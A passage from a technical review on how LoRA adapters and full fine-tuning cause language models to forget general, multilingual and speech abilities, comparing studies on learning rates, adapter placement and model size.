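Broader training data changed the result. On a mixture of about 326,000 examples, including conversations, maths problems and code, full fine-tuning had the best general score after two passes (66.0%, against 64.9% to 65.3% for the adapters) but the worst after six (62.1%, against 62.9% to 65.7%). The fully fine-tuned model learned faster and was already at its best after two passes, so a developer who stopped there would have seen no advantage from LoRA.

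### LoRA against other adapters

When Lee and colleagues compared LoRA variants, they didn't measure forgetting. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, did. They compared plain LoRA with five other methods:

- DoRA trains the size and direction of each row of a weight matrix separately.
- PiSSA starts the adapter from the strongest singular components of the base matrix, and MiLoRA from the weakest.
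- OFT and HRA multiply the base matrix by rotations or reflections instead of adding an update.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 examples of maths or code, tuned the learning rate for each method and repeated each run with three seeds. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on Wikipedia text. The table shows the results for Llama after training on code.

| Method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Rise in loss |
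|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.7% | 50.8% | 0 |
| LoRA | 37.0% | 54.8% | 0.011 |
| DoRA | 37.8% | 56.1% | 0.014 |
| HRA | 35.6% | 55.6% | 0.015 |
| MiLoRA | 37.8% | 54.1% | 0.023 |
| OFT | 39.0% | 54.4% | 0.025 |
| PiSSA | 40.5% | 53.9% | 0.043 |

LoRA forgot the least in 9 of 12 settings. It had the lowest average forgetting in both code settings and four of the six maths settings. When an image model was taught to draw a particular cat, LoRA changed the model's other images least in three of four settings. One of the exceptions shows how much the learning rate matters. With the smallest adapters for Qwen, LoRA got its best maths score at a high learning rate, and at that rate it forgot more than any other method.

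PiSSA's heavy forgetting may come from changing the strongest singular directions of each matrix. Li and colleagues reset these directions to their pretrained values in the trained models. For every method, this reduced forgetting more than resetting the middle or weakest directions, but it also lowered the LoRA-trained Llama model's maths accuracy by about 27 points.

Li and colleagues' experiments are well controlled, and they are a good reason to prefer plain LoRA to its variants when retention matters. But the experiments didn't include full fine-tuning, so they don't show that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning does.

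### A large advantage on BERT

The largest gap in LoRA's favour comes from a much smaller model. Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, trained BERT-base on four text classification tasks in turn and measured how much accuracy fell on the earlier tasks. Over five seeds, the average drop was 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with a rank-8 adapter on two of the attention matrices. These figures do not measure the loss of abilities from pretraining.

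The fully fine-tuned model nevertheless finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%. These figures also reveal how much each model had learned in the first place. Three of the four tasks could be forgotten, so average accuracy immediately after learning each task was

final accuracy + ¾ × average forgetting

This gives 79.4% for full fine-tuning and 60.0% for LoRA. Always choosing the more common label would also average about 60% across these four validation sets, so the adapter may have learned almost nothing that it could later forget.

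The learning rate is a likely reason. Pandey reports the same rate, 0.00002, for both methods, but LoRA usually needs a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning. Repeating the experiment with a separately tuned rate for LoRA would show how much of the advantage remains.

Pandey attributes the low forgetting to freezing most of the model, because other versions with few trainable weights behaved similarly. Training only the final classifier led to 3.1 points of forgetting, whereas training the whole last layer as well led to 13.2. But these versions may also have forgotten less because they learned less. Low average forgetting could also hide a serious loss on one task. When Pandey extended the LoRA sequence to six tasks, average forgetting was 5.6 points, but accuracy on the paraphrase-recognition task fell by more than 35 points.

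Shuttleworth and colleagues got the opposite result with RoBERTa, a similar model, even though LoRA and full fine-tuning had done equally well on the first task.

### Best learning rate or equal gain

Researchers often tune each method for the target task and then compare how much the best model from each has forgotten. This can give the opposite answer to comparing models that improved equally on the target task. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

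| Method | Learning rate | Target gain | General loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Low | 18 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning | Best for the target | 20 | 8 |
| LoRA | Low | 12 | 1 |
| LoRA | Best for the target | 17 | 3 |

At the best learning rate for each method, LoRA loses 3 points and full fine-tuning loses 8, so LoRA appears to forget less. But a developer satisfied with LoRA's gain of 17 could use full fine-tuning at the low rate, gain 18 and lose only 1 point. Comparing the methods at similar gains is better for deciding whether LoRA itself protects general abilities, while comparing them at their best rates is useful to someone who will always choose the highest target score.

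The pattern in the invented example is realistic for full fine-tuning, since Joshi and colleagues found that the last few points of gain on science questions came with a similarly large loss of general abilities. Biderman and colleagues compared models at many target scores, but they got those scores by varying the length of training at a chosen learning rate. Stopping early isn't equivalent to using a lower learning rate, because much of the damage can happen near the start of training.

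### Whole trade-off curves

In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) varied the learning rate and the length of training. For each method, they plotted learning against forgetting for every saved model and kept the Pareto frontier, the models that no other model from the same method beat on both measures.

They pretrained a small GPT-2 model with about 123 million weights on 8 billion tokens, so they knew exactly which optimiser had produced it. Then they trained it on maths problems, using four learning rates for full fine-tuning and five for LoRA, with ranks from 4 to 128. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on held-out pretraining text.

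When full fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pretraining, it gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than LoRA. For any LoRA model, the researchers could find a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Larger LoRA ranks generally gave a better trade-off than smaller ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that low rank protects the model from forgetting.

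Liu and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B for one pass over the maths instructions Biderman and colleagues had used. They tried full fine-tuning at learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0001, and LoRA at rates from 0.00005 to 0.0005 with ranks of 16, 64 and 256. Full fine-tuning with AdamW, the optimiser used to pretrain Llama 2, again gave the best trade-off. When they kept only the best learning rate for the target task, they reproduced the earlier finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less.

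This explains much of the disagreement, but it doesn't overturn all of the earlier result. The test on the 7-billion-weight model covered only maths, where Biderman and colleagues had already found little or no advantage for LoRA. They found LoRA's largest advantage on code instructions, where the two models with equal target scores were 18.5 points apart on the general tests. A lower learning rate might have closed that gap for full fine-tuning, but that would need to be tested.

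Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Near the end of pretraining, small changes in any direction barely affect the loss on general text at first, so the damage depends on the square of the change. With some further simplifications, the damage from changing one layer is proportional to

½ × average of ‖ΔWx‖²

where ΔW is the weight change and x is an input to the layer from general text. A low-rank change can make this large or small, depending on whether it acts on the directions that general inputs use. The researchers argue that pretraining with a particular optimiser gives those inputs a characteristic pattern, and that weight changes from the same optimiser suit it best. For example, models trained with AdamW have sparser inputs, with more of their size in a few large entries, than models trained with Muon, a newer optimiser.

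Their theorem compares optimisers for full fine-tuning under strong assumptions. They extend the argument to LoRA only in a remark, so the case against LoRA depends on the experiments.

### Equal learning and equal forgetting

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, compared models trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning after both had learned the same amount. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from four benchmarks, then trained it on the ones it got wrong, one benchmark at a time. Afterward, they counted how many of those questions it now got right and how many of its earlier right answers it had lost. The LoRA adapters had rank 16 and covered only the attention matrices.

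| Benchmark | Learned: full | Learned: LoRA | Forgotten: full | Forgotten: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 168 | 168 | 188 | 176 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 191 | 193 | 264 | 286 |
| ARC-Challenge | 104 | 104 | 88 | 79 |
| CommonsenseQA | 86 | 86 | 163 | 164 |
| Total | 549 | 551 | 703 | 705 |

In this experiment, LoRA gave no overall protection against forgetting compared with full fine-tuning. With each method, the model got about 22% of the 3,215 questions it had originally answered correctly wrong after training.

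The result may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning, though, because Yang and colleagues used plain gradient descent for this comparison. Liu and colleagues found that plain gradient descent caused much more forgetting than AdamW for the same amount of learning. The forgotten questions also came from the same benchmarks as the training questions, so the test provides little evidence about abilities such as writing code or following instructions.

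The choice of training questions creates another problem. The model's preferred option was wrong in every training example, so the model could improve by learning to avoid its first choice. This would turn right answers into wrong ones without erasing any knowledge. Some evidence of this comes from a longer-lasting change to the same model, in which the researchers fully fine-tuned it on the wrongly answered questions from all four benchmarks together. It lost 91.7% of its right answers, while random guessing would have kept at least a fifth of them.

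The more ordinary comparison by O'Neill and colleagues, on customer tasks, also found no clear advantage for LoRA in general instruction following.

### When LoRA learns as well

If LoRA forgets less mainly because it learns less, its advantage should shrink in settings where it learns as well as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines investigated when this happens, using Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, ranks from 1 to 512 and a separate search for the learning rate in each setting. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets under two conditions:

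- The adapter covers all the layers, especially the feed-forward matrices. A rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices alone learned less well than a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward matrices, even though they had about the same number of parameters.
- The adapter has enough capacity for the information in the training data.

The best learning rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. In some settings, large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank didn't help.

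A rough calculation can show whether an adapter has enough capacity for a dataset. Thinking Machines estimates that a typical dataset contains at most about one bit of information per token, and cites earlier work showing that networks can store about two bits per parameter. A rank-256 adapter on all the layers of Llama 3.1 8B has 700 million parameters, so it could hold about 1.4 billion bits. That is more than enough for the 73 million tokens of code instructions in the 2024 comparison, but far too little for 20 billion tokens of raw code. The comparison used Llama 2 7B, which is a similar size, and rank-256 adapters did match full fine-tuning on the code instructions but not on the raw code.

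Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own answers, needs much less capacity. Thinking Machines estimates that the method it used provides about one bit per answer. That comes to 320,000 bits in one maths experiment with 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, and adapters of this size learned as well as the fully fine-tuned model.

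These results don't show that the two methods forget equally. Thinking Machines measured loss and rewards on the target tasks, and models with identical target scores can perform differently on other tasks. For example, the models that Biderman and colleagues trained on code instructions had almost the same HumanEval score but very different scores on tests of general ability.

The results support the claim that LoRA can forget less than full fine-tuning when developers tune each method only for the target task. But LoRA doesn't guarantee less forgetting when both methods improve equally on that task.

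## What happens to languages outside the training data

Developers often train an adapter in one or two languages and attach it to a model that works in dozens. Researchers have reported that the model can then do better in the other languages too, stay about the same, or start answering in the wrong language or in gibberish.

### How languages share weights

A multilingual model processes every language with mostly the same weight matrices. Wijewardhana, Reyes and Ranathunga (2026), in *Which LoRA?*, gave Urdu, Swahili and Hindi text to versions of Llama 3.1 8B that they had fine-tuned with adapters. They converted the internal vectors after each layer into words and used software to identify the language of those words. English dominated in the middle layers and was less common in the outer ones. Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, cite earlier research that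 describes a similar pattern, in which the middle layers mostly process meaning and the first and last layers handle particular languages.

A simplified example shows why sharing can help or hurt. Suppose a layer's input has one entry for meaning, one for English and one for French. An English sentence is (1, 1, 0) and its French translation is (1, 0, 1). An adapter with a single row A learns from the English sentence alone to produce an effect of 1. If A starts at zero, its first two entries grow equally, giving (½, ½, 0). On the French sentence, the adapter produces an effect of ½. If the effect is better reasoning, French benefits as well. If the effect is to answer in English, the adapter also pushes French answers towards English.

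Three kinds of failure can follow:

- The model answers in the wrong language, although it can still use the right one.
- The model answers in the right language but makes more mistakes, because it has lost some skill.
- The model's output collapses. It repeats a word or syllable over and over, or writes nothing at all.

A single quality score can't tell these apart.

### How a model learns to answer in the wrong language

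Liu and Niehues studied the first kind of failure most closely in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025). They used a dedicated translation model, M2M-124, in two sizes (175 and 615 million weights), and three general instruction-following models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 7 billion weights, and Llama 3 8B. They trained the models on two datasets in which every sentence pair included English.

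| Dataset | Sentence pairs | Languages paired with English | Languages left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 117,000 | Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian, Chinese | Hebrew, Japanese, Ukrainian |
| Large | 54 million | Javanese, Malay, Tagalog | Indonesian |

They then tested three kinds of translation that were missing from the training data. With an unseen source, the model translates from a language left out of that data, such as Japanese, into one it trained on. With an unseen target, it translates into a left-out language. With an unseen pair, such as German to Czech, it trained on both languages but never as a pair.

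The unseen pair was the hardest of the three cases for the instruction-following models, though it may sound like the easiest. Every German sentence in the training data came with an English translation, so a model could learn to associate German input with English output and rely less on the instruction. For German to Czech, that association predicts the wrong output language. Japanese input has no such association because the model never trained on it. English input has none because it came with several target languages, and only the instruction specified which one to use.

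The table shows results for Llama 3 8B with a rank-8 adapter trained on the small dataset. The researchers trained one version with English instructions and another with instructions in the target language.

| Translation | Right language: base | English instructions | Target-language instructions | COMET: base | English instructions | Target-language instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained directions | 97.9% | 96.7% | 97.5% | 76.9 | 81.4 | 81.7 |
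| Unseen source | 97.9% | 98.4% | 98.5% | 81.1 | 82.8 | 82.9 |
| Unseen target | 93.5% | 94.1% | 95.1% | 71.8 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Unseen pair | 85.1% | 22.1% | 82.0% | 63.8 | 57.2 | 70.9 |

With English instructions, the adapter improved translation quality everywhere except on unseen language pairs, where the share of answers in the right language fell from 85.1% to 22.1%. The model could still write Czech, since its translations in the trained directions had improved. COMET understates the failure because translations with the right meaning in the wrong language still receive some credit. It fell by only a tenth, while BLEU fell by more than half, from 10.9 to 4.4.

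Training a new adapter with instructions in the target language prevented most of the damage, probably because an instruction written in Czech is a much stronger cue for a Czech answer than the word "Czech" in an English sentence. This shows that developers can avoid the failure, but not that a Czech prompt would repair an adapter already trained with English instructions. The failure also isn't universal, since the other models forgot very little when trained on the same small dataset.

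### Language codes and instructions

M2M-124 chooses its output language based on a special token in front of the text, not an instruction. After training on the large dataset, its scores for translating into unseen languages fell almost to zero. Liu and Niehues suggest that the model loses its ability to interpret a language's token when that token never appears during fine-tuning.

Qwen2.5 0.5B was trained on the large dataset in two separate runs, one with written instructions and one with language tokens. On four translation directions whose target language was not in the dataset, the average COMET score was 64.0 before training, 65.3 after training with instructions and 60.9 after training with tokens.

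This supports their explanation, but not strongly. Qwen had already learned to follow instructions, while the tokens were new to it, so the version with tokens started at a disadvantage. For English to Indonesian, where Qwen was already good enough for a meaningful comparison, the base model scored 71.6, the version with tokens 72.1, and the version with instructions 80.9. The version with tokens gained far less than the version with instructions, but it hadn't forgotten anything by this measure.

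The researchers also trained models to produce similar internal vectors for sentences with the same meaning in different languages. For the smallest M2M model, this reversed a loss of 7.5 COMET points on unseen pairs. It didn't prevent losses of more than 10 points on unseen targets. Both results make sense, because making German and English input look more alike weakens the false cue but gives the model no practice with an unused language token.

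### More training data and more forgetting

The large dataset caused much more forgetting than the small one in every model. Because the two datasets also differ in languages and quality, Liu and Niehues repeated the experiment with subsets of the large one. With 12,000 sentence pairs per language pair, scores barely changed. With 120,000, the models began to forget, especially when translating into unseen languages. With 1.2 million, the forgetting was severe. More data also allowed more training steps, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of extra sentences from that of longer training.

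Qwen2.5 7B forgot roughly as much with a rank-8 adapter on all the attention and feed-forward matrices as it did with full fine-tuning. The learning rate was 0.0005 for the adapter and 0.0001 for full fine-tuning, which had been unstable at higher rates. The researchers didn't choose either rate to limit forgetting, and Joshi and colleagues had found heavy forgetting at 0.0001 when they fully fine-tuned a model from the same family. The comparison is good evidence that a low-rank adapter doesn't automatically protect other languages, but it doesn't show how the two methods would compare at gentler settings.

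### Adding a few examples in another language

The false cue comes from the mix of languages in the training data, so an obvious remedy is to change the mix. Wijewardhana and colleagues tried this on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 English examples, with 0%, 1%, 10% or 50% of them replaced by examples in Urdu, Swahili or Hindi. The plain LoRA adapters had rank 8 and a learning rate of 0.0002. Each result in the table is an average over three seeds.

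| Share in the other language | Urdu | Swahili | Hindi | English, in the Urdu runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.4 | 61.1 | 72.3 | 89.7 |
| 1% | 67.2 | 64.4 | 74.8 | 89.4 |
| 10% | 60.3 | 59.3 | 73.8 | 88.7 |
| 50% | 61.7 | 59.8 | 73.7 | 87.2 |

Just 50 examples raised the score in each language by 1.8 to 3.3 points. The standard deviation between seeds was 1.0 to 2.8 points, so no single gain is convincing. But the researchers also tested four LoRA variants, one of them in two configurations, and scores rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of adapter and language. Shares larger than 1% usually gave lower scores than 1% did, both in the added language and in English.

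The experiment provides little evidence about forgetting. The researchers published no scores for the untrained model, tested only one other language at a time, and checked retention only in English on the task they had just taught. They also fixed the total number of examples, so a model trained on half Urdu saw half as many English examples, which alone could explain its slightly lower English score.

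A related test shows that poor learning can look like forgetting. After training on 2,000 Urdu examples, the model scored 58.7 in English and 52.3 in Urdu. After training on 2,000 English examples, it scored 84.4 in English and 62.7 in Urdu. The Urdu examples taught the task less well, even in Urdu, so the low English score after Urdu training doesn't show that the model had lost any English.

### Losing skills after training on 200 languages

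Training on more languages doesn't prevent every loss. In *MoE-LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation*, Srivastava, Dag and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on raw web text, with a learning rate of 0.0002. They used 132 training runs to search for good settings on ten languages, then trained seven selected designs on 96 languages and again on 200.

Two of the seven designs were plain LoRA adapters with ranks of 2 and 4. The other five contained several small adapters, called experts, and adjusted how much each one contributed. In some, a router selected which experts to use for each token. The hope was that different experts would specialise in different languages and interfere with each other less.

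| Test | Ability | 14 large runs compared with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Belebele | Reading comprehension | All 14 worse |
| FLORES | Predicting translated sentences | 13 better, 1 with no clear difference |
| SIB-200 | Identifying a text's topic | 2 better, 6 worse, 6 with no clear difference |
| Taxi1500 | Text classification | 5 better, 9 with no clear difference |

The median loss on Belebele ranged from 1.4 to 3.4 points across runs, or roughly 7% to 18% of the base model's margin above guessing. The gains on FLORES were small, at 0.4% to 1.4% of the base model's bits per byte, and they don't mean that the model writes better translations.

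These results come from languages that were in the training data, so missing languages can't fully explain the loss in reading comprehension. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that training on raw text makes a model better at predicting text but gives it no direct practice at choosing an answer from a passage, though they haven't tested this.

The training data were also unevenly spread across languages. In the 200-language set, half of the text came from five combinations of language and script, and 90% came from 26. English had only 31 documents. If Llama had learned to answer questions mainly from English text, the near-absence of English could have weakened that skill in every language. A training run with more English would test this.

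Adding experts didn't solve the problem. With 96 languages, the plain rank-2 adapter had the smallest median drop on Belebele, at 1.4 points. With 200 languages, it tied for the smallest with one of the expert designs, at 1.8 points. The plain adapter also processed more text than any expert design, because the researchers gave each run the same amount of time and plain LoRA is faster. The expert designs did no better even though they had less training that could cause damage. With only one run per design at each scale, small differences between designs aren't reliable evidence, but Belebele scores dropped in all 14 runs.

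Languages in which the base model was weak tended to gain the most or lose the least. On Belebele, this may partly be because a score near chance can't fall much further. The researchers found the same pattern when they measured the base model's ability in each language with a different test. That rules out random error in the Belebele scores as the cause, but the limited room to fall could still explain part of the pattern.

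### Restoring some layers

If the middle layers hold skills that all languages share, developers might recover those skills by undoing the changes there. Ahuja and Blevins tried this with Gemma 3 4B. They first trained all its weights, not an adapter, on a combined 25 billion tokens in 32 languages, with a learning rate of 0.00005. The model became much better at predicting text in those languages, but its average Belebele score fell from 69.9% to 60.2%. Scores fell by 6.6 to 12.3 points in each of the five language families.

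They then restored six layers at a time to their original weights. The table shows how this changed the trained model's scores. The model has 34 layers, numbered from 0.

| Layers restored | Belebele, points | Translation, chrF |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | +2.2 | +0.3 |
| 5–10 | +4.1 | +0.8 |
| 10–15 | +5.9 | −3.5 |
| 27–32 | +0.4 | −18.5 |

Restoring layers 10 to 15 recovered more than half of the lost reading comprehension but made translation worse. Restoring layers near the end barely affected comprehension but ruined translation. This fits the idea that late layers are important for writing in a particular language. A developer who chose which layers to restore using only a multiple-choice test could damage the model's writing without noticing.

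The researchers also trained a separate model for each language family, with and without freezing layers 10 to 15, and tested all the models on 22 related languages that weren't in the training data.

| Model | Belebele: trained languages | Belebele: languages left out |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.9% | 65.2% |
| Joint training | 60.2% | 53.0% |
| One model per family | 69.6% | 62.6% |
| One model per family, layers 10–15 frozen | 71.1% | 63.6% |

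Performance fell more in languages outside the training data in every case. With the middle layers frozen, the family models scored above the base model in the languages they had trained on, but still 1.6 points below it in the others. The difference was even larger for text prediction. In the Austronesian family, joint training reduced perplexity from 11.8 to 6.2 in the trained languages but raised it from 14.0 to 28.4 in omitted languages such as Māori and Malagasy.

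The separate family models trained at a learning rate of 0.00002, less than half the rate for joint training, and for fewer steps. Either difference could account for much of their better retention, so the table doesn't show that separate family models are safer in general.

Joint training raised the average chrF translation score in the trained languages from 33.3 to 53.7. However, the base model had scored only 22.2 from Russian into English, which is surprisingly low for such a common pair, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce an answer in the expected format. For languages left out of training, translation into English improved from 31.8 to 51.3, while translation from English hardly changed (34.4 to 34.6).

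### Repetition and empty answers

*PatMT2* (Su and Cheng, 2026) describes an adapter whose worst failures were easy to see, though a simple automatic check would have missed them. Su and Cheng adapted Hy-MT2-7B, a translation model, to patents in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean. They trained rank-32 adapters on the attention matrices in two stages. The first stage used about 3 million records at a learning rate of 0.00005, and the second used about 4.2 million at 0.00002. The average BLEU score for patents rose by 8.8 points.

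They then gave the adapted model one sentence in each of 38 languages that weren't in the training data. It translated 34 of them correctly and fluently, including sentences in Khmer, Burmese and Kazakh. Of the other four:

- Tibetan produced a repeating loop of about 18,000 characters.
- Mongolian produced a single syllable again and again.
- Tamil produced one word 1,949 times.
- Uyghur produced a translation of the instruction instead of the sentence.

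A check for empty answers would have passed all 38. Su and Cheng found the failures only by reading the output.

Testing one sentence per language can reveal a serious failure, but it can't show that the model handles a language reliably. A model that fails on a fifth of all sentences in a language would pass a one-sentence test 80% of the time. The researchers also give no results for the original model on these sentences, so some of the four failures may have existed before the adaptation. They note that the training data, the original model's weaknesses and the way the software generates text could all have contributed.

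When Su and Cheng stored the adapted model's weights at lower precision, some of the failures disappeared, but in one format the model began to fail in Gujarati. This suggests that the model was close to failing in several languages, since such a small change could break or repair one. An earlier, abandoned version of the adapter caused more forgetting. It had a higher rank and learning rate and was applied to more matrices. Its setup also included an instruction that limited the languages and a fault that corrupted some training examples. Su and Cheng changed all of these together, so the improvement can't be credited to any one change.

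Ahuja and Blevins saw a different kind of collapse, in which their model for Austronesian languages gave empty answers to 57.5% of translation requests in languages it had trained on, and to 38.9% when they repeated the test. Restoring layers 27 to 32 to their original weights cut this to 7.0%. Restoring the same layers in the joint model had ruined translation, so a repair that works for one trained model can harm another.

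### Translation adapters that did almost no harm

Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, found almost no forgetting. They adapted the 0.6- and 1.3-billion-weight versions of NLLB-200, a translation model that covers about 200 languages. Their rank-16 adapters covered only the query and value attention matrices. They trained each adapter to translate from English into one of 13 languages, using three passes over about 1,000 English sentences.

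The training used reinforcement learning, so its data contained no translations to copy. For each sentence, the model generated several translations, and two other models scored them. Training then made the translations with above-average scores more likely. Translation improved in all 13 languages, by up to 5.0 points on chrF++, a version of chrF.

The researchers also tested the adapters on French, Hindi and Russian. Across 39 checks, the average score rose by 0.34 points, and the largest drop was 0.16. They classed only one loss as forgetting, a 0.75-point drop in Hindi caused by an adapter trained on ordinary translation examples for Belarusian.

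The frozen base model, which Garcia-Estrada and colleagues credit, can't be the full explanation, because every LoRA adapter leaves the base model frozen, including those that caused heavy forgetting in Liu and Niehues's experiments. The short training and small adapters are more likely reasons. Training on its own translations may also have kept the model closer to its original behavior. The checks used French, Hindi and Russian, which all have plenty of training text, so they don't show what happened to languages with much less, such as Tibetan or Uyghur.

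Longer training was less safe, even for the target language. In a second experiment with 10,000 steps, the Tibetan adapter's score fell below 2 points unless the researchers stopped early and kept the best version. They traced this to the formula that turns scores into training signals:

signal = (score − average score) / (standard deviation + 0.0001)

Suppose one translation scores 0.1 above the average and the standard deviation is 0.1, giving a signal of about 1. Later in training, the translations become nearly identical and the standard deviation falls to 0.001, so a translation that scores only 0.001 above the average gets a signal of about 0.9. Meaningless differences then change the adapter almost as much as real ones did, and the output eventually breaks down.

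### Where to put an adapter for speech

Speech recognition models make it easier to see which part of a model is responsible for a loss of ability. Whisper, for example, has an encoder that processes the sound and a decoder that produces the text. In *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition*, Xiao, Mahmudi and colleagues (2026) trained Whisper-small (244 million weights) on Lelepa, a Pacific language for which they had 3.55 hours of recordings. They used a learning rate of 0.0001 for both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

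| What they trained | Lelepa: character errors | English: word errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 15.7% |
| All weights | 27.3% | 26.2% |
| LoRA on both parts | 28.4% | 21.2% |
| LoRA on the encoder | 29.9% | 31.3% |
| LoRA on the decoder | 34.7% | 18.3% |

Adapting only the encoder damaged English the most, even though the model learned Lelepa slightly less well than when both the encoder and decoder were adapted. Less learning usually means less forgetting, so this is good evidence that the adapter's position matters. The encoder processes the sounds of every language, and the frozen decoder was trained on the vectors the encoder produced before it was adapted. Adapting only the decoder caused much less forgetting, but the model also learned less.

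With adapters on both parts, LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, and the model learned Lelepa about equally well with either method. The size of LoRA's advantage in English is uncertain because the paper also reports an error rate of 18.9% for what appears to be the same setup, but both figures are well below the 26.2% for full fine-tuning. In French, the word error rate rose from 24.3% to 27.8% with LoRA and to 40.3% with full fine-tuning.

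LoRA didn't protect a language that the model had only just learned. When the researchers trained on Nafsan, another Pacific language, and then on Lelepa, the word error rate on Nafsan rose from 53.2% to 84.4% with LoRA. With full fine-tuning, it fell slightly, from 47.0% to 45.7%. But the fully fine-tuned model had hardly learned Lelepa, with a word error rate of 83.7% compared with 68.6% for LoRA, so it could be expected to forget less Nafsan.

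### When other languages are at risk

The clearest danger is a dataset in which the model can predict the output language without using the instruction. Developers can check for this before training by counting the output languages paired with each input language. If an input language has only one, the model may learn to ignore requests for any other, even after a little training. Writing the instructions in the output language greatly reduced this problem for Llama 3 8B.

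How strongly training changes the model matters more than the amount of data. The patent adapter was trained on millions of records and still handled most of the languages in its small test, whereas Liu and Niehues saw severe forgetting with 1.2 million sentence pairs per language pair. They used learning rates 10 to 25 times higher and adapted more of the model's matrices. The base models and tests also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it agrees with the direct experiments on learning rates.

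Languages that the base model knows poorly seem to benefit most from being in the training data and to be the most likely to get worse if left out. Three of the four failures in the patent test were in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur, which have relatively little text online, while the NLLB-200 adapters did no harm in three widely used languages. A developer who checks only French and Russian could easily miss damage in the languages most at risk.

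Including a language in the training data protects the model's ability to predict text in that language, but not necessarily its other skills in it. Llama 3.1 8B got worse at reading comprehension in its training languages while it was being trained on a different task, and perhaps because of it. An adapter is therefore most likely to be harmless if its training is short and gentle, its examples don't tie an input language to a single output language, and the base model already knows the other languages well.

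## Whether larger models lose less

Studies disagree on how model size affects forgetting. Some report that larger models forget less, which could be because they have more room for a new task alongside their existing abilities. Others report that larger models forget more, or that size makes no consistent difference. The experiments used different training methods, amounts of data and learning rates, which could account for much of the disagreement.

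### The early results

*Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) found that larger pretrained models lost less performance on an old task while learning a new one. The experiments mostly used image classifiers.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported the opposite for language models in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning*. They trained all the weights on a series of tasks, and forgetting got worse as the models grew from about 1 to 7 billion weights. But Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, cite the study as evidence that forgetting shrinks with size, whereas Riemer and colleagues read its figures as showing that forgetting grows with size.

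### A law in which size protects

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) give the most systematic evidence that larger models lose less. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, then fine-tuned each on 12 kinds of text, such as scientific papers, emails and computer code. They varied the amount of fine-tuning text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and mixed in 0% to 5% pretraining data. All 1,500 runs used full fine-tuning, so the resulting scaling law doesn't directly describe LoRA adapters.

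The law predicts a model's loss on pretraining data after fine-tuning:

L = L₀ + A D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

- L₀ is the loss on pretraining data before fine-tuning, so the rest of the formula is forgetting.
- D is the number of different tokens in the fine-tuning data. With more data, the model takes longer to reach its best result on the target text, and it drifts further in the meantime.
- N is the number of weights in the model.
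- p is the share of the training mix that comes from pretraining data, from 0 to 1.
- A, B, α and β are positive constants, which the researchers fitted separately for each kind of text. They have nothing to do with the adapter matrices A and B or the scaling factor.
- E is a fitted rise of about 0.05 that doesn't depend on the model's size. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which is very low at the end of pretraining. Going back to a higher rate undoes some of the benefit.

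Larger models forget less under this law because N is in the denominator. Doubling N shrinks the middle term by 20% to 43%, depending on the kind of text, while doubling D increases it by 7% to 39%. Mixing in pretraining data also reduces forgetting. For scientific papers, where B is 544, a 1% share reduces it as much as making the model 6.4 times larger.

The table shows the rise in loss that the law gives for scientific papers with no pretraining data mixed in. The constants are A = 1,523, α = 0.74, β = 0.30 and E = 0.06.

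| Weights | 300,000 tokens | 30 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| 1.27 billion | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The law's average error is 0.49% of the whole loss, not of the rise. For a loss of 3, that is about 0.015, which is small compared with a rise of 0.68 but not with one of 0.07.

The amount of pretraining text and the fine-tuning learning rate also changed with model size. The researchers pretrained each model on 100 tokens per weight, so the larger models processed more text. They set the fine-tuning learning rate to a thirtieth of each model's highest pretraining rate, or about 0.000033 for the three smallest models and 0.00001 for the two largest. The lower rate could have made the larger models seem less prone to degradation.

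It probably isn't the whole explanation. In one test, Bethune and colleagues fitted the law only to the three smallest models, which shared a learning rate, and to datasets of up to 3 million tokens. The law then predicted the losses of the two largest models on bigger datasets with an average error of 0.83%.

### Adapters that did more damage to larger models

Riemer and colleagues got the opposite result with LoRA. They used versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, all of which already followed instructions. They trained each adapter on 1,000 examples of one of five writing tasks:

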